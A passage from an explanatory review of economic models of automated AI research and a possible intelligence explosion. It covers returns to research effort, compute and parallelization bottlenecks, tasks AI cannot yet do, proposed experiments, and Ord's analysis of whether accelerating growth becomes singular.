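| Lower λ | 0.91 | 1.01 | 0.90 | 107% | 0.8 times | 11 times |
| Exponents from *GATE* | 0.40 | 0.32 | 1.25 | 95% | 1.3 times | 17 times |

The last two rows are on opposite sides of the threshold, but they would be hard to tell apart during the first year and a half. Over that period, the size of λ − β matters more than whether *r* is above 1.

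### Counting better AI as more researchers

Extending the models from human to automated research requires assuming that λ and β stay the same, although both partly reflect how people do research. It also requires a rule for how much research labour better software provides. The rule *E* = *kA* is easiest to defend when software improvements only reduce the compute needed to run AI. If they halve the compute each copy needs, a company can run twice as many copies of the same researcher.

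Existing estimates of *r* for AI measure how much less compute it takes to train a system to a given level, not how much less it takes to run one. A company usually uses savings in training compute to train a better system instead of running more copies of the old one. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable". They add that nobody knows how similar *r* would be for training efficiency and running efficiency.

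Suppose effective labour grows as *A*^*m* instead of in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates if *m* × *r* is above 1, so an *m* of 2 would halve the returns needed for an explosion, and an *m* of one half would double them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that give a rough idea of *m*. One set covers how strongly capability responds to training efficiency, and the other covers how much extra running compute it takes to make up for a less capable model. Multiplied together, they imply an *m* between about 1 and 2. On this evidence, assuming proportionality would, if anything, understate how easily progress accelerates. But the estimates come from separate studies of different tasks and different generations of models, so they don't support a precise correction.

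They also apply only if a larger quantity of weaker AI can replace a better one, which Ho and Whitfill doubt. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that the standard model implies that some number of first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford. Cunningham and colleagues doubt the whole conversion. They say it isn't obvious what equation should combine people, AI and compute, because the returns to greater intelligence are poorly understood. Forethought's later simulation still uses the simple rule that research labour is proportional to the level of software.

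The value of *r* also depends heavily on how software progress is measured. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of annual gains in training efficiency that range from 1.5-fold, for pretraining at small scale, to 10-fold, for all the methods used to build a model. They assume that research inputs tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of inputs gives an *r* of about 0.4 with the lowest estimate and about 2.1 with the highest.

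### Software and compute grew together

Because compute was growing rapidly in the years behind the estimates of *r*, the calculation may credit extra researchers with progress that really came from extra chips. An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the true law is

growth rate of *A* = *E*^0.8 × *C*^0.2 / *A*,

where *C* is the compute used for experiments. Suppose also that the number of researchers grows at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year and compute at 120 percent. On a steady path, software then grows at 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 120, or 56 percent a year. An analyst who looks only at researchers divides 56 by 40, gets an *r* of 1.4 and predicts an explosion. But the true returns to research labour are 0.8. If compute stops growing when AI takes over the research, each doubling of software takes about 15 percent longer than the last.

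To separate the effects of labour and compute, analysts need cases in which one grew and the other did not. The experiments Ho and Whitfill propose could provide such cases.

Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that pretraining methods improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. Forethought suggests this could be because each increase in compute opened up a new set of easy discoveries, since nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. With compute fixed, researchers would have to keep searching the same set after making its easiest discoveries, and β would be higher than the historical record suggests.

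Ho and Whitfill tried to allow for compute directly. They estimated inputs from OpenAI's growth in staff and compute between 2022 and 2025, giving compute a weight of two thirds because it took up roughly that share of research spending. This puts *r* at about 0.96 when staff and compute grow together. Cunningham and colleagues get about 1 by a similar method. If only labour grows and the weights stay the same, *r* falls to a third of that value. Ho and Whitfill apply the same cut to their estimates based on authors, which lowers the range from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.63. This is the most direct argument against a software-driven explosion that the standard equation offers. But it depends on how easily research labour can replace compute, and spending shares from a period when both were growing are weak evidence about that.

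Other corrections could raise *r*. Most estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model for particular tasks or giving it better tools. Forethought thinks that including these gains could raise *r* by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities as well as efficiency could raise it by a similar amount. These increases are justified only if the count of researchers already includes the people who produced the additional gains.

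Counting authors can also bias *r* in either direction. For example, language models have benefited from ideas in computer vision, but a count limited to papers on language misses the people who had those ideas. Leaving them out doesn't bias *r* if their numbers grew at the same rate as those of the authors counted. If their numbers grew more slowly, total research effort also grew more slowly than the count, and the true *r* is higher than estimated. Ho and Whitfill think this is plausible for estimates based on OpenAI's own inputs, because those estimates ignore academic research, which has probably expanded more slowly than the leading companies.

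Forethought combines these considerations by judgement. Its best guess for *r* is about 1 to 4 while compute is growing and about 0.5 to 2 once compute is held constant. Most of the second range is above 1, which makes an explosion hard to rule out, but the range is too wide and the adjustments behind it are too rough to establish that one would happen.

### An equation tested at a few percent a year

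Even a perfect estimate of *r* is useful only if the equation still holds. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers have validated such equations against growth of a few percent a year, far below the rates an intelligence explosion could produce. Productivity in the American data doubled about once every fifty years, while software in the worked example doubles in 4.5 months at the start and in two weeks once the pace has risen tenfold.

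Forethought also gives broader reasons for the form of the equation. If easy discoveries come first and each one improves software by some percentage, repeated doublings of total research effort should produce repeated doublings of software quality. Over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels similarly fell by a roughly constant proportion with each doubling of total production. Forethought accepts that most of this evidence is speculative or indirect, but still thinks the equation is more plausible than the main alternatives.

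The transistor and solar panel records span several orders of magnitude, so they show that a constant relationship between effort and improvement can last a long time. But that effort accumulated over decades, which left time to build factories, run tests and learn from the results. An automated workforce could supply the same amount of effort in weeks. Efficiency has doubled within a year in some of the AI fields used to estimate *r*, much faster than in the American economy, but Erdil and colleagues point out that they had too little data to test whether the equation fits those fields.

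## Which limits on research appear only when research labour becomes abundant?

The standard models use estimates from years when researchers were the scarce input. A shortage of chips for experiments, or of separate problems to work on, slowed progress only a little then and is hard to detect in the data. After full automation, the same shortage could leave most of a workforce of millions with nothing useful to do. Tasks that AI can't do pose a similar problem, because nobody notices which tasks these are while people do all the work.

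### Compute for experiments

Testing an idea in AI usually means training a model with it, which takes compute. Automation would multiply the researchers without adding chips, so its effect depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. If compute becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers and a cost-minimizing company responds by using 2 percent more compute per researcher, σ is 2. Economists call two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If σ is zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

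The usual formula combines labour *E* and compute *C* into a single research input:

research input = [*w* × *C*^ρ + (1 − *w*) × *E*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ.

Here *w* is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes *C*^*w* × *E*^(1−*w*), which economists call a Cobb-Douglas function.

Suppose compute stays at 1 while labour rises from 1 to 1,000. In a Cobb-Douglas function where labour's exponent is one third, research input rises tenfold, because the cube root of 1,000 is 10. In a CES function with equal weights and σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and research input rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. Similarly, if a team spends half its time thinking and half waiting for experiments, making the thinking instant would at most double its speed.

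The next table gives research input, as a multiple of its starting level, when compute is fixed and the weights are equal.

| σ | Labour × 2 | Labour × 1,000 | Labour × 1,000,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1.41 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | 1,000 | no limit |

The rows barely differ when labour only doubles. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that economists often estimate these elasticities from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. It calls extending them to an intelligence explosion "truly heroic".

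The estimates matter because sceptics have relied on them. The research group Epoch AI cited a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argued that a similar figure in AI research would end a software-driven explosion before efficiency improved tenfold. Other estimates for the wider economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI progress to between 2 and 100 times its present pace.

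### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ for AI research itself. They assembled 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering headcount, wages, compute and the price of renting chips. They assumed that each company did its research as cheaply as it could. If so, σ is how strongly compute per employee responds to wages relative to the price of compute.

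Their first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, each halving of the price of compute relative to wages goes with about six times as much compute per employee. Compute and labour would be strong substitutes, so a fixed supply of chips would not cap the pace of progress.

Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate on the assumption that useful experiments must grow as models do, so that a company needs experiments close in size to its largest training runs. They counted these experiments by dividing research compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity of substitution between such experiments and labour was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra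 experiments.

Both results follow from the shrinking share of research spending that went to wages. In the first version, compute became much cheaper relative to staff, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on it. They must have been buying far more compute per employee, as one would expect if it could replace staff. The second version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. Since companies spent a growing share of their money on experiments that were becoming more expensive, they probably couldn't do without them.

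If σ is above 1, the standard condition applies, and progress accelerates after full automation when *r* is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by labour's exponent must be above 1. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI.

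These conditions concern growth without limit, but even if growth has a ceiling, that ceiling can be high. With a σ of 0.83, a thousandfold increase in labour raises research input tenfold. If the pace of progress rose in proportion, a year would bring as much progress as a decade at the earlier pace, although progress would then slow as ideas became harder to find.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to choose between these outcomes. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. Josh You of Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimates that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. An error in the ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant. If it changed over the decade,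 it could make the second estimate in particular unreliable, because assuming a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, which helps to explain why that equation accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated: when Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold. They later co-wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues that calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

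Ho and Whitfill's correction for compute cuts *r* to a third of its value and corresponds to the intermediate case in which σ is 1. They based labour's exponent on OpenAI's 2024 budget, where compute was 59 to 75 percent of research spending, depending on what one counts. Even at 59 percent, their central estimates of *r* for the three subfields would all be below 1. This limit is much milder than a hard ceiling, since research could still become several times faster when AI first takes over, then slow down.

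Labour's measured share of spending also describes only the time at which it was measured. In the example with a σ of 0.5, the share corresponding to labour's contribution falls from one half to about a tenth of a percent as labour grows a thousandfold. A modeller who assumed that the share stayed at one half would predict a 32-fold increase in research input, whereas research input in the example only doubles.

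### Can small experiments replace large ones?

The two estimates differ because of their assumptions about whether experiments must grow along with the largest models. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, calls it a key crux whether algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If researchers can predict the outcome of a full-sized run from one a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand useful experiments instead of one.

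In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it raises the number of experiments only once. AI would have to keep finding ways to learn from ever smaller runs. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and that more research could plausibly improve these methods. They also warn that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales.

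Forethought argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought sees no sign that it did. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero but weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the number of researchers grew over the same period and could have partly made up for the drop in experiments.

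There is also a problem that better experiments wouldn't solve. Some algorithms may be useful only in large training runs, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of this:

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*,

where *A* is the quality of algorithms and *T* is training compute. If *T* is 100, improving *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Improving *A* further achieves nothing until the company has more compute for training. In this version, even perfect automated researchers would soon run out of improvements that their employer could use.

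The past bias towards large-scale algorithms may be a result of how companies chose to do research. Compute was growing quickly, so they had much more reason to look for methods that would work well with more of it than for methods suited to a fixed supply. An AI told to improve itself on fixed compute might look for different methods, as some academic laboratories do today. The historical record doesn't show whether the bias came from companies' choices.

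Forethought has several other reasons to expect a higher σ than economists find elsewhere. Factories can't easily reorganise around a sudden influx of workers, but fast-thinking AI might reorganise a research programme in days or weeks. Estimates from manufacturing measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. And developers need only one way to improve AI without large experiments, such as building better tools for existing models or improving training data.

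On these grounds Forethought puts σ between about 0.83 and 1. It gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without extra hardware. The σ range rests largely on a judgement that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress more than tenfold, and probably more than thirtyfold. That judgement draws on conversations with AI researchers about how they would use such help, but it assumes much of what the sceptics dispute. The automated researchers would also use chips that could otherwise run experiments, so less compute might be left for experiments when they arrive.

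### Dividing research among a million workers

Even if experiments were free, a million researchers working at once would need a million different useful things to do. Duplicating research doesn't double discoveries the way duplicating a factory doubles output, because two teams that make the same discovery have made only one. Ho and Whitfill objected that the standard equation puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026) adds such a limit in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*.

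Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, adds a second quantity to the model:

effective research input = the smaller of raw research input and parallelization capacity.

Raw input is the research effort available. Capacity is how much effort can be split into separate tasks and recombined using existing tools and methods. Anthropic's software for running teams of AI agents, for example, raises capacity. Trammell thinks capacity has usually grown fast enough that a lack of researchers was the more important limit.

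If λ is 0.5 and a field with a capacity of 20,000 researchers grows from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the standard equation gives a speed-up of √1,000, or about 32. With the limit, only 20,000 researchers count, so the speed-up is √20, or about 4.5. If the field never had more than 20,000 researchers before automation, the equations with and without the limit fit its history equally well.

Better tools could raise this limit, however. With a capacity of 200,000, the speed-up would be about 14-fold. Trammell finds three possible outcomes, depending on how fast capacity grows. If it grows as fast as research effort, the standard forecast holds. If it grows more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, there is still an explosion, but a slower one. If it grows just fast enough to keep progress exponential, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

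In the standard equation for AI, research input grows at the same rate as technology, because the number of automated researchers is proportional to software quality. The equation still has a version of the intermediate case. If capacity is the limit from the start, then with the exponents Chan and colleagues use (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01), progress accelerates only if each doubling of software quality raises capacity by more than about 65 percent. If each doubling raises capacity by 74 percent, it takes about 93 percent as long as the last. The pace of progress then takes about four and a half years to rise tenfold, compared with 17 months if capacity is never a limit.

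This weakens the evidence from past values of *r* only if software has grown faster than the research effort behind it. In that case, an explosion is possible in Trammell's model but depends on a parameter that researchers have barely studied. If software has grown more slowly, the model still predicts no explosion on fixed inputs.

More chips would only partly relieve the problem. A company can't run every possible experiment at once and keep the best result. A model with 10 trillion parameters, each a single bit, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many even to store. Some steps in an experiment must also wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one. Researchers must also learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating work, which becomes harder as their numbers grow.

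Trammell gives several reasons why AI might do better than people here. Copies of a model can start with identical knowledge and share code and experimental records without years of training. Capacity could therefore jump when machines take over from people. In the example above, a tenfold jump would raise the speed-up from 4.5 to 14. But a single jump doesn't make capacity keep growing, so a population of automated researchers that kept doubling would eventually outgrow the new capacity.

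Similarity can also be a handicap, because copies of today's models tend to share the same biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. Developers may eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, since a model is much easier to alter than a brain. Until then, a workforce of copies might have less capacity than one would expect from how easily the copies communicate.

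Another reply is that AI researchers could become better as well as more numerous, for example by developing better judgement about which experiments to run. Trammell accepts this, so the model limits the gain from having more researchers but leaves open how large the gain from having better ones could be.

### The work that AI can't do

Both of the previous limits could apply even after AI can do every research task. Before then, progress may depend on the tasks AI can't yet do. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed the best-known version of this argument in 2017. If production requires many tasks, and doing more of one can't make up for a shortage of another, the essential tasks that are hard to improve will limit total output.

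A research project might consist of 100 days of work in a fixed order. If AI takes over 90 days' worth and does it ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days, and research is about five times faster. If AI becomes a thousand times as fast as people, the project still takes slightly more than 10 days. But if it also takes over nine of the ten remaining days, the project takes 1.1 days, and research is about 91 times faster than at the start. Once AI is fast, widening the range of things it can do speeds up research far more than making it faster.

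*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) includes both effects in a general model of research. The speed-up depends on what share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The example of the 100-day project has a very strong bottleneck because it assumes that people freed from other tasks can't help with the remaining ten days of work. If they could share that work, research would go faster still.

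The same problem can arise inside the software that researchers are trying to improve. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that needs two processes, each of which initially uses half the compute. If AI can improve only one of them, even infinite improvement in that process only doubles the system's efficiency. Some components also have little room to improve. Code that already uses a chip at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

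AI progress might then come in spurts, speeding up while AI works on the easier part and stalling until it learns to help with the harder part. Cunningham and colleagues expect larger gains where people or programs can check results cheaply, as when AI tries to reduce the cost of running a model. New model designs are more expensive to test. A strong acceleration early in the automation of research could therefore stop well before full automation, and it would be hard to predict from the first months how long it would last.

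The main counter-argument is that the list of tasks AI can't do is getting shorter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models this with a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed stock of compute. In the model, better AI does more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already perform, and can also perform a larger share of all tasks. That share never reaches 100 percent, and the most important factor is how fast the remaining human share shrinks.

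Suppose ten days of human work remain in the 100-day project and AI completes everything else almost instantly. If λ and β are both 1, each doubling of software quality makes further progress twice as hard. To keep progress steady, the human work must then halve with each doubling, from ten days to five and then to two and a half. If it shrinks faster than that, progress accelerates even though some human work always remains.

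Chan and colleagues cite a similar result from a model of both software and hardware by Davidson and others, in which fast enough automation could in principle overcome the tasks that hold progress back. They add that nobody has data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will limit progress. The argument shows that weak links need not prevent an explosion, but not that AI will take over the remaining work quickly enough.

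METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, discusses the work of Cunningham and colleagues and concludes that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming. The candidates it lists include data and the compute needed to train AI, run it and do experiments. METR says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is a fair reading of such thin evidence, but several moderate limits could still slow progress considerably if they applied together.

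### Measuring the limits before they bind

Companies can learn about these limits before full automation, because they can already run large numbers of AI agents on a single problem. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents a well-defined task for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each team makes. At some size, extra agents will mostly repeat one another's work or spend their effort on coordination. Researchers could then improve the coordination tools and see how much larger a team can get before this happens.

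One suitable task is the NanoGPT speedrun, an existing public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) describes it as a miniature version of research into training large models, with a long public record of human contributions. By April 2026, AI agents had made four recent improvements.

A larger team may achieve less per agent because its members get in one another's way, or because it has already found the easy improvements. These two causes of diminishing returns are hard to separate, but comparing teams with the same total effort would help. If ten agents working for 100 hours make more progress than 1,000 agents working for one hour, the larger team's shortfall must come from working in parallel, since both teams did 1,000 agent-hours of work.

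METR (2026) estimated that each further 1 percent improvement in the speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour, and compared this with the cost of using agents. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. This suggests that extra effort from those agents soon lost its value, but it doesn't establish whether the cause was poor coordination, a shortage of good ideas or the limits of one generation of models. The curve for agents also came from a single run.

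The paper behind Trammell's article also suggests studying the history of the speedrun to see whether past improvements work independently. If they do, researchers could in principle have found them all at the same time. If many work only in combination with earlier ones, researchers probably had to find them in sequence, and a much larger team would have saved less time.

To measure how much compute limits research, Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying the amount of labour as well as the compute budgets, which Ho and Whitfill would vary alone. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest using AI agents as the labour. Their cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

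Managers' answers would have to be very precise to distinguish between plausible values of σ. With equal weights, doubling the researchers raises research input by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 41 percent if it is 1, and few managers could judge their own team's output that closely. Experiments with agents are more promising because they can increase labour a hundredfold or more while keeping compute for experiments fixed. With a hundred times the labour, research input would roughly double if σ is 0.5 and rise tenfold if it is 1, a difference that even a rough measurement could detect.

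Ho and Whitfill also propose testing directly whether algorithms developed on small training runs work on large ones, and running controlled experiments to measure how much past progress came from better data. If most of it did, a thousand times as many researchers might run short of suitable data instead of chips. Confirming that an algorithm works in the largest training runs means paying for a run of that size, which only a few companies could afford.

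*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that new data on automation may not settle the argument, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. This is a problem for figures on the share of code that AI writes, which either side can explain. It is less of a problem for randomised experiments on labour and compute, because they test some of those assumptions. These experiments would still measure today's agents with today's tools, and Trammell's model depends on how quickly capacity grows, so researchers would need to repeat the same test as the agents and tools improve.

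## Can growth observed before takeoff show whether an explosion will follow?

In the standard model, if doublings of software quality start to take less and less time after full automation, an intelligence explosion is under way. Progress will keep accelerating and reach infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that progress reaches infinity in this model because of the particular equation modellers chose. Under other reasonable equations, it accelerates forever without reaching infinity. Even a perfect record of past growth can't show which equation will hold in future.

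### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

Growth is exponential if *A* rises by the same percentage in every period. It is super-exponential if that percentage rises without limit, so that *A* eventually overtakes any exponential. Singular growth is a special case of super-exponential growth in which *A* would reach infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a literally infinite result. As with the 1960 population forecast, we can conclude from the date of the singularity only that the equation must have stopped applying by then.

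With compute held fixed, the standard model after full automation has the form d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*p*, where *p* = 1 + λ − β. Growth is exponential if *p* is exactly 1, but *A* reaches infinity in finite time (a singularity) if *p* is even slightly higher, say 1.001. In this model, a rising growth rate always leads to a singularity, so anyone who uses it will treat evidence of acceleration as evidence of a coming singularity.

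Ord instead lets the pace of progress depend on *A* in any way at all, as long as it stays positive:

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*).

At level *A*, a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ gives

time to reach infinity = ∫ d*A* / *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity.

If this total time is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the total is 1, so *A* becomes infinite after one unit of time. If *f*(*A*) = *A*, the time needed to reach any level is the logarithm of that level, which has no upper limit, so exponential growth never reaches infinity.

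If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, where log is the natural logarithm, growth is super-exponential because the percentage growth rate, log *A*, keeps rising. But *A* stays finite at every date, because the time needed to reach a given level depends on the logarithm of that level's logarithm, which has no upper limit. Starting from 2, *A* reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 3 × 10¹⁶ after four.

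Every local test for acceleration gives a positive result on this curve. The growth rate is always rising, and each doubling takes less time than the last. A more refined test is whether a 1 percent improvement in software raises the pace of progress by more than 1 percent. On this curve it always does, because the pace rises by 1 + 1/log *A* percent. In the standard model the pace rises by *p* percent, and *p* is 1.39 with the exponents that Chan and colleagues use. An analyst who measured this curve when *A* was 13 would also get 1.39 and, relying on the standard equation, would wrongly predict a singularity.

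Few equations behave this way. If the pace is *A* × (log *A*)² instead, growth is singular again. Ord still finds the form *A* log *A* plausible if the two factors have different causes. For example, *A* might be the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's productivity might rise slightly as the community grows, in proportion to log *A*. Ord concedes that duplicated work or a shortage of easy ideas could easily push growth outside this narrow range. If feedback were truly continuous, this class of equations would have little practical importance.

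### Two laws that agree until it matters

The blow-up condition depends on the total time needed to pass through every level of *A*, including levels nobody has reached. Suppose someone had measured *f* perfectly for every *A* from 1 to 1,000. Those measurements would be consistent with *f* being proportional to *A*² beyond 1,000, which makes growth singular, and with *f* being proportional to *A*, which does not. Slow early growth can't rule out a singularity either, because *f* could still rise fast enough later to produce one.

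The invented law for researchers failed in the same way, because it changed suddenly beyond the data. But the problem also arises with two smooth laws that never change. In this invented example, both start with *A* at 1 and a growth rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. Under the power law, the growth rate is proportional to *A*^0.39. Under the logarithmic law, it is proportional to 1 + 0.632 × log *A*. While software improves tenfold, the two growth rates never differ by more than about 10 percent.

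| Software quality compared with the start | Months under the power law | Months under the logarithmic law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 times | 15.5 | 17.3 |
| 1 million times | 16.6 | 23.4 |
| 10¹⁰⁰ times | 16.6 | 51 |
| Infinite | 16.6 | never |

(The power law reaches infinity a little sooner here than the 19 months calculated earlier for the same exponents, because the growth rate starts rising at once instead of after a full doubling.)

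The logarithmic law is the faster of the two at first. To tell them apart before software has improved tenfold, an observer would have to measure the growth rate to within a few percent at several levels. Published estimates of efficiency gains disagree far too widely for that.

The table also shows that the distinction might matter little in practice. Even under the law with no singularity, software becomes a million times better in less than two years. Ord gives a similar example in which monthly growth rises from 10 percent to 20 percent and then 30 percent. If that pattern continued, *A* would grow as *e* raised to the power 0.05*t*², with *t* in months. This curve has no singularity either, but it rises more than a thousandfold in the first year.

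### Generation time

The equations so far have treated feedback as continuous, as if each tiny improvement immediately helped produce the next. But developers have to finish an improved AI before it can do any research. Ord compares this feedback to the howl of a microphone placed too close to a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A continuous equation works well there because the steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can take months or years.

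The generation time *T*ₙ is the time that round *n* of the loop takes, and *A*ₙ is capability after that round. Suppose each round adds the square of current capability. Starting from 1, the values are 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. The continuous version of this rule, *f*(*A*) = *A*², reaches infinity after one unit of time. With separate rounds, capability is finite after every round. If rounds have a minimum length, only a finite number fit before any given date, so there is no singularity, however large the gains.

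A singularity is possible only if the rounds keep getting shorter. Ord proves that capability reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … has a finite total.
- The gains in capability, added together, have no upper limit.

If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability never rises above it. If the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, capability passes every level before that time runs out, because some round takes it past any given level and every round finishes before then.

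Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's puzzle about fitting infinitely many steps into a finite time. Rounds must shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to stay finite. If round *n* takes 24/*n* months, the rounds last 24, 12, 8 and 6 months and so on. A hundred rounds take about ten years, a million take about 29, and the total grows without limit. If round *n* takes 24/*n*² months, infinitely many rounds fit into less than 40 months.

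Larger gains can't compensate for rounds that shrink too slowly. If round *n* takes 24/*n* months, there is no singularity even if each round multiplies capability by a huge factor. If it takes 24/*n*² months, there is one even if round *n* adds only 1/*n* to capability. So how quickly the rounds shrink matters more here than how much better each AI is than the last, which is what discussions of takeoff mostly concern.

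Doubling time, the measure most people track, can also mislead. Suppose every round of improvement takes three months but the gains keep growing. Once a single round improves capability a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, the average doubling time is nine days. It will keep falling towards zero, but there will never be a singularity, because the rounds aren't getting shorter.

In the continuous equations, growth accelerated without reaching a singularity only as a narrow exception. Once feedback takes time, this becomes the usual result whenever the gains per round grow fast enough but the rounds can't shrink to nothing. This affects how to interpret models built on economists' growth equations. One example Ord discusses is the simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which produces a singularity within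 six years if AI takes over all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors. A singularity in such a model is good evidence that the assumed feedback is strong, but not that the loop can become arbitrarily short.

### Doublings that take half as long each time

The best-known example of a shrinking generation time comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985). In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, he assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every four years when only people work on it, and that the rate of improvement is proportional to the size of the computer science community. Machines as capable as people would enlarge that community, and each dollar spent on them would add more members as computing became cheaper.

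In Solomonoff's equations, the community becomes infinite at a finite date for any positive level of spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, this takes 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold therefore makes the wait less than five times as long. Solomonoff didn't believe the community would become infinite, and warned that such results usually mean the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. He forecast instead that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the 11 years.

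Ord uses a simpler version in which AI researchers run on the computers they are improving. When computers become twice as fast, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the rest take 12, 6, 3 and so on. The total is

24 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 48 months.

Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to produce new chips. The first four doublings still take 45 months and make computers 16 times as fast. The fifth takes three months instead of one and a half, so at month 48, when speed becomes infinite in the original version, computers are only 32 times as fast as at the start. The next table shows how much the outcome depends on this minimum.

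| Shortest possible doubling | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 32 times the start | 512 times |
| 1 month | 64 times | about 260,000 times |
| 1 week | 256 times | about 10¹⁸ times |
| No minimum | infinite | |

None of the versions with a minimum is singular, but their growth rates differ so much that knowing a minimum exists is much less useful than knowing roughly how long it is. With a three-month minimum, computers get 16 times faster in the final year. With a one-week minimum, growth is so fast that the model would certainly fail for some other reason long before month 60.

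Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times could fall to zero. Some loops in AI development, such as inventing a new way to print the finest features on chips, take decades. Others, such as designing a better initial training run, take months. An AI can rewrite its scaffold, the surrounding software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds, but that affects only a small part of its ability. If the underlying model never changes, rewriting the scaffold will probably soon stop helping.

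### From human speed to machine speed

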